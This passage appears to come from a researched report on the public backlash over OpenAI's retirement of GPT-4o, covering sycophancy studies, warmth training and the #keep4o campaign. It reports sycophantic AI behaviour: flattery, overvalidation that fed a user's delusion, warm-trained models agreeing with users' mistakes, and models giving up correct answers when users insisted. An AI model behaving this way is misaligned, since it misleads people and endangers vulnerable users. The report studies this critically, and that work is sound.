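The OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me", meaning the unusual conversations, and that he had not appreciated their scale before OpenAI tried to retire the model. He said many of the private messages asking him to bring GPT-4o back were "clearly written by 4o", which he found "a bit hair raising". There is no record of whether McLaughlin shared this reaction. People can sincerely mean what a chatbot writes for them, but using GPT-4o to write these appeals was awkward because the model had been accused of telling people what they want to hear.

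Many users denied that they liked GPT-4o for its flattery. A Reddit user called Spring Living asked why people assumed that they had liked it for its "over the top praise and glazing", and said the real reason was that it was better at creative work. Moll, who posted on X, said GPT-4o had been a calming presence during rocket attacks, and that empathy mattered more to many people than benchmarks or coding. On OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a user with ADHD said GPT-4o "followed half-formed thoughts" and helped with brainstorming, but found GPT-5 "stiff and formal".

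Users who complained about GPT-5's creative work and McLaughlin, who claimed it wrote better than any other model, may both have been right about the version they were using. According to Mowshowitz, roon explained that only the thinking model had "the real writing improvements", and that ChatGPT did not always switch to it. Most people who asked for a story probably got the fast model, since Altman reported that even after a sharp rise, only 24 percent of Plus users and 7 percent of free users were using a reasoning model on a given day.

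Yudkowsky's argument is also weakened by the other reasons users had to protest, besides any drop in sycophancy. In the same week, OpenAI had given them a broken router, tighter limits, a colder tone and the sudden loss of a familiar tool. The protest is therefore poor evidence of whether GPT-5 was less sycophantic, and OpenAI's tests are better evidence that it was. Yudkowsky's warning about devotion to a model was better founded. Naito makes the related point that once people are attached to a model, a company finds it harder to change or withdraw it, even for safety reasons.

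The users' accounts also have limits, because people can sincerely value comfort and creative help from a model that flatters them, and they may be less likely than others to notice the flattery. In *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (Daring Fireball, 2025), John Gruber found GPT-4o's manner "transparently phony" and was surprised by how many people it had fooled. But his reaction doesn't show that everyone who missed the model had been fooled, and Lai's figures suggest a mixture of motives.

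A commenter in *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thought OpenAI could conclude either that sycophancy is frightening and worth great effort to avoid, or that a model's popularity depends on it. Another poster, xl8harder, thought OpenAI faced a dilemma, because if it refused to give these users what they wanted, a more exploitative company would provide it.

### A warmer GPT-5

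OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT warmer without making it flatter users. It had launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), and Altman now said ChatGPT needed much more customization for individual users. In mid-August the company also made GPT-5's default personality friendlier. Its announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality.

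The company gave no figures for those tests, so outsiders could not check the claim. Its examples were also poorly chosen, because they closely resemble "Great question!", the phrase Gruber had used to illustrate sycophancy. Such praise is honest if the model reserves it for good questions, but giving it to every question is flattery, if only slight. OpenAI did not say how the model would decide which questions deserved it.

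When Altman first mentioned a warmer GPT-5, Mowshowitz predicted that "the sycophant really is going to make a comeback". The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted by Futurism, said that people want self-destructive things and that companies like OpenAI have strong incentives to supply them. Some users still mourned GPT-4o's "depth" and "emotional resonance", which a few friendly phrases had not restored.

The change annoyed people who had liked GPT-5 as it was. A developer in the forum thread complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies. The developer had been using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, found its "clinical" manner transformative for work, and had grown "quite attached" to it within a week.

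## November 2025 to the end of 2026: warmer models and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and described it as warmer, more conversational and more emotionally aware. In August it had added a few friendly phrases to GPT-5, and now it was promoting warmth as a main feature. A spokesperson told the news site Axios that people often conflate warmth with sycophancy, but that the two "come from different behaviors in the model". According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, the spokesperson said OpenAI could "train and test these behaviors independently", and so could make ChatGPT friendlier without making it more agreeable or less accurate. The statement included no measurements.

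Many of GPT-4o's admirers were not won over by GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's Reddit question session about it turned hostile. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) says users found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o and more "managed". It accuses GPT-5.2, released a month later, of "Honeyed Suppression", meaning refusals phrased with feigned empathy.

McLaughlin lists GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on his personal page among the models he helped to train, but does not say there whether he worked on their tone. No statement by him about their warmth, or about GPT-4o, was found from November 2025 or later. One possible exception is a post about seeing dozens of requests a day to keep GPT-4o, which TBPN Digest's *GPT-4o's companion users may have saved it from retirement* (2025) attributes to "OpenAI researcher Aiden Gomez". Aidan Gomez runs a different AI company, Cohere, so the name is probably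 wrong, but it is unclear whether the digest meant McLaughlin.

### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Testing warmth and sycophancy separately is fairly easy, by rating a reply's tone and checking its facts, but training them separately is harder because a change meant to affect one may also affect the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, published evidence of this problem in July 2025, months before GPT-5.1, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Nature published a revised version the following April, titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

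The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts, and checked a random sample of 50. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the warmer replies, and asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

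The warm versions made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. On average, the training added about seven wrong answers per hundred, and the gap changed with what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers per 100 from the warm versions |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and deference or admiration toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
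| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The abstract reports a larger effect of 10 to 30 percentage points, which can't be the average for plain questions.

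Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one of them. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same conversations, errors rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13, so training on rewritten conversations was not enough to cause the loss of accuracy. Telling a model to be warm in a system prompt also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent than with warmth training.

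The experiment shows that one common method of training models to be warmer also makes them less accurate, but the researchers "do not claim that all possible methods" would have the same effect. Their training did not reward the models for staying accurate. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. OpenAI penalized sycophancy directly when it trained GPT-5, so it may have avoided the problem.

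The result also depends on how the researchers defined warmth, which included "validating language" along with empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may start to validate their mistakes too. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from the validation rather than from friendliness itself.

Even so, the experiment makes OpenAI's assurance harder to accept without figures. Although the rewritten replies were supposed to be as accurate as the originals, the models still learned to make more mistakes. A company that makes a model warmer needs to test whether it is still as accurate, especially with users who are sad and mistaken.

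### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the #keep4o complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold. They gave GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the same 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager's search for an AI friend. They ran each script five times with each model. Another AI model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

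Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. The differences in safety were clearer. GPT-5-mini recognized crises better than GPT-4o (9.20 against 8.41) but was worse at avoiding risky advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the danger in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

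Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. Their evidence for this is weak. Their system prompt told all three models to "be warm", which could have hidden differences in how warm they are by default. They also tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API, whereas the protesters were mostly comparing GPT-4o with larger models in ChatGPT. A clinical empathy score also leaves out the humor and creative give-and-take that many users said they missed. The finding that GPT-4o was slower to notice danger is more useful because it bears directly on whether OpenAI should have kept the model.

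### People trust the model that agrees with them

Users can't rely on their own judgment to protect them from sycophancy. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues at Stanford University published a study of this in *Science* in March 2026. Lee (2026) summarizes it in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"). The researchers gave 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, real requests for personal advice and compared the replies with people's answers.

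In 39 percent of cases, people told the person asking that they had acted rightly. English-language reports said the models did so "49% more often", which would put them at about 58 percent. Lee argues that the gap was 49 percentage points, which would put them at about 88 percent. He notes that the most agreeable model, one of Meta's, reached 94 percent, 55 points above the human figure.

The team also used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters on each story had blamed the writer, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of the stories.

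The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make peace. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent.

In April 2025, McLaughlin hoped that confiding in models would make people well adjusted. Cheng's results suggest that this depends heavily on whether the model will tell people when they are in the wrong. The results also fit the fact that users had preferred that month's flattering GPT-4o update in testing.

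### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. It said it had brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

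OpenAI did not say how many users it was counting. TBPN Digest had put ChatGPT's audience in November at 800 million people a week, 20 million of them paying. 0.1 percent of that weekly audience is 800,000 people, and the same share of daily users would be fewer. The #keep4o movement objected that free users could not select GPT-4o, and called the percentage "statistical gaslighting". The objection has some force, because 800,000 people would be 4 percent of paying subscribers.

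Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but this did not fully preserve the model people knew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API on 17 February. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four months after launching it, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users who had grown used to GPT-5.1 as a substitute had to adjust again within weeks.

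### The safety case against GPT-4o

OpenAI did not mention sycophancy or harm to users in its announcement, but others had been criticizing GPT-4o for both for months. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that his conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits over harm attributed to GPT-4o followed in November.

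Axios reports that Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Canada who had never been mentally ill, asked ChatGPT about the number pi and ended up caught in a delusion. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the transcript and found that more than 80 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks deserved to be flagged for faults such as overvalidation and unwavering agreement.

The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that GPT-4o remained dangerous after the April 2025 rollback and appears to have been a major driver of psychosis and suicides. In November 2025 the OpenAI employee "roon" wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." He later deleted the post.

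None of this shows how often GPT-4o caused harm. The lawsuits contain allegations, and people already in crisis may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15 percent sent messages suggesting heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But the figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they can't be attributed to GPT-4o, and some of these people would have had such symptoms anyway. The stronger argument against GPT-4o is that it tended to agree with users and was slow to recognize danger, which together are bad for anyone losing touch with reality.

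There was also a safety argument for keeping GPT-4o. TBPN Digest pointed out that if people who used it as a companion moved to unfiltered open models, OpenAI could no longer monitor them or moderate what they were told. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already making their own substitutes.

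### What the campaign demanded

In a press release dated 10 February, the #keep4o campaign asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in ChatGPT, release its text-only weights so others could run it, and apologize publicly. The campaign threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on the day of the retirement.

The release's best argument is that OpenAI gave too little notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August 2025, but OpenAI gave 15 days. The release also says that on a livestream in October, Altman said the company had "no plans to sunset 4o". He also answered "Yes" when someone asked whether adults would get older models back without rerouting. Having no plans to retire a model is not a promise to keep it forever, but subscribers could reasonably have expected more than 15 days' notice.

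ChatGPT had begun rerouting some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to other models in September. The campaign calls this silent and undisclosed, which is only partly fair, because Wu notes that OpenAI had announced on 2 September that it would reroute some sensitive conversations whichever model the user had picked. But users who had chosen GPT-4o could still be switched to another model partway through a conversation.

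The release rejects the charge of sycophancy and describes GPT-4o as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people. It cites the campaign's own survey of 604 users, in which 47 percent of those who used the model for accessibility said their therapists viewed this positively. Respondents were probably supporters of the campaign, and they were reporting their therapists' views secondhand. The release also misuses Lai's study of the August protest. It says Lai found a "neurological" form of bereavement, which an analysis of X posts could not detect, and it treats a figure based on 31 posts as firm.

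In its release, the campaign accuses OpenAI's staff of a "culture of contempt" and cites specific incidents. Besides roon's remark about GPT-4o, it cites his parody of the Sermon on the Mount, in which a heckler begs to keep the model. It also says that a second employee had ChatGPT analyze a subscriber's complaint and posted the result, and that a third advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach. The release does not name McLaughlin, and no evidence has turned up that he mocked these users.

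Roon could have been right that GPT-4o was badly aligned and still have been unkind to the people losing it. OpenAI had sold the model partly on its warmth, so it was foreseeable that some users would become attached to it. Ridicule also made it easier for the campaign to dismiss the safety argument as contempt.

### What the protesters wrote

Wu published the largest study of the movement in August 2026. It covers 61,846 original X posts tagged #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, to sort the posts by theme, stated reasons and demands.

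Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count in two categories. As in Lai's smaller study, attachment was an important motive but one of several.

In 46 percent of the 27,560 posts under the hashtag that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they asked for continued access to GPT-4o. In under 4 percent they asked for long-term preservation or independent use, the category that includes releasing the weights, even though open weights were one of the three main demands in the press release.

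These percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement between a human and five AI models. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, the campaign's May 2026 case to OpenAI, includes an earlier analysis, apparently of the same posts. In that analysis, 36 percent of reasons also concerned a trusted relationship, but only 18 percent concerned failed replacements, compared with Wu's 28 percent. The figure for trusted relationships therefore seems fairly robust, but the figure for failed replacements evidently depends on how one sorts the posts.

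The campaign continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The May document included a request for OpenAI to restore paying users' access to the model or sell it as a separate legacy tier. TechRadar's *OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but some users still refuse to let it die* reported that fans also bought a looping video billboard in Times Square for GPT-4o's "birthday".

### Sycophancy in autumn 2026

On 11 October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending") that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. McLaughlin had praised GPT-5 for this fourteen months earlier, saying he trusted it to push back.

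Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots that at first reject an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, can later repeat it if the user keeps insisting. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tianyu Jiang, as saying that the models "will give up" after a few turns. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study. The Oxford experiment put each question in a single message, so it could not have detected a model that answers correctly at first but changes its answer under pressure.
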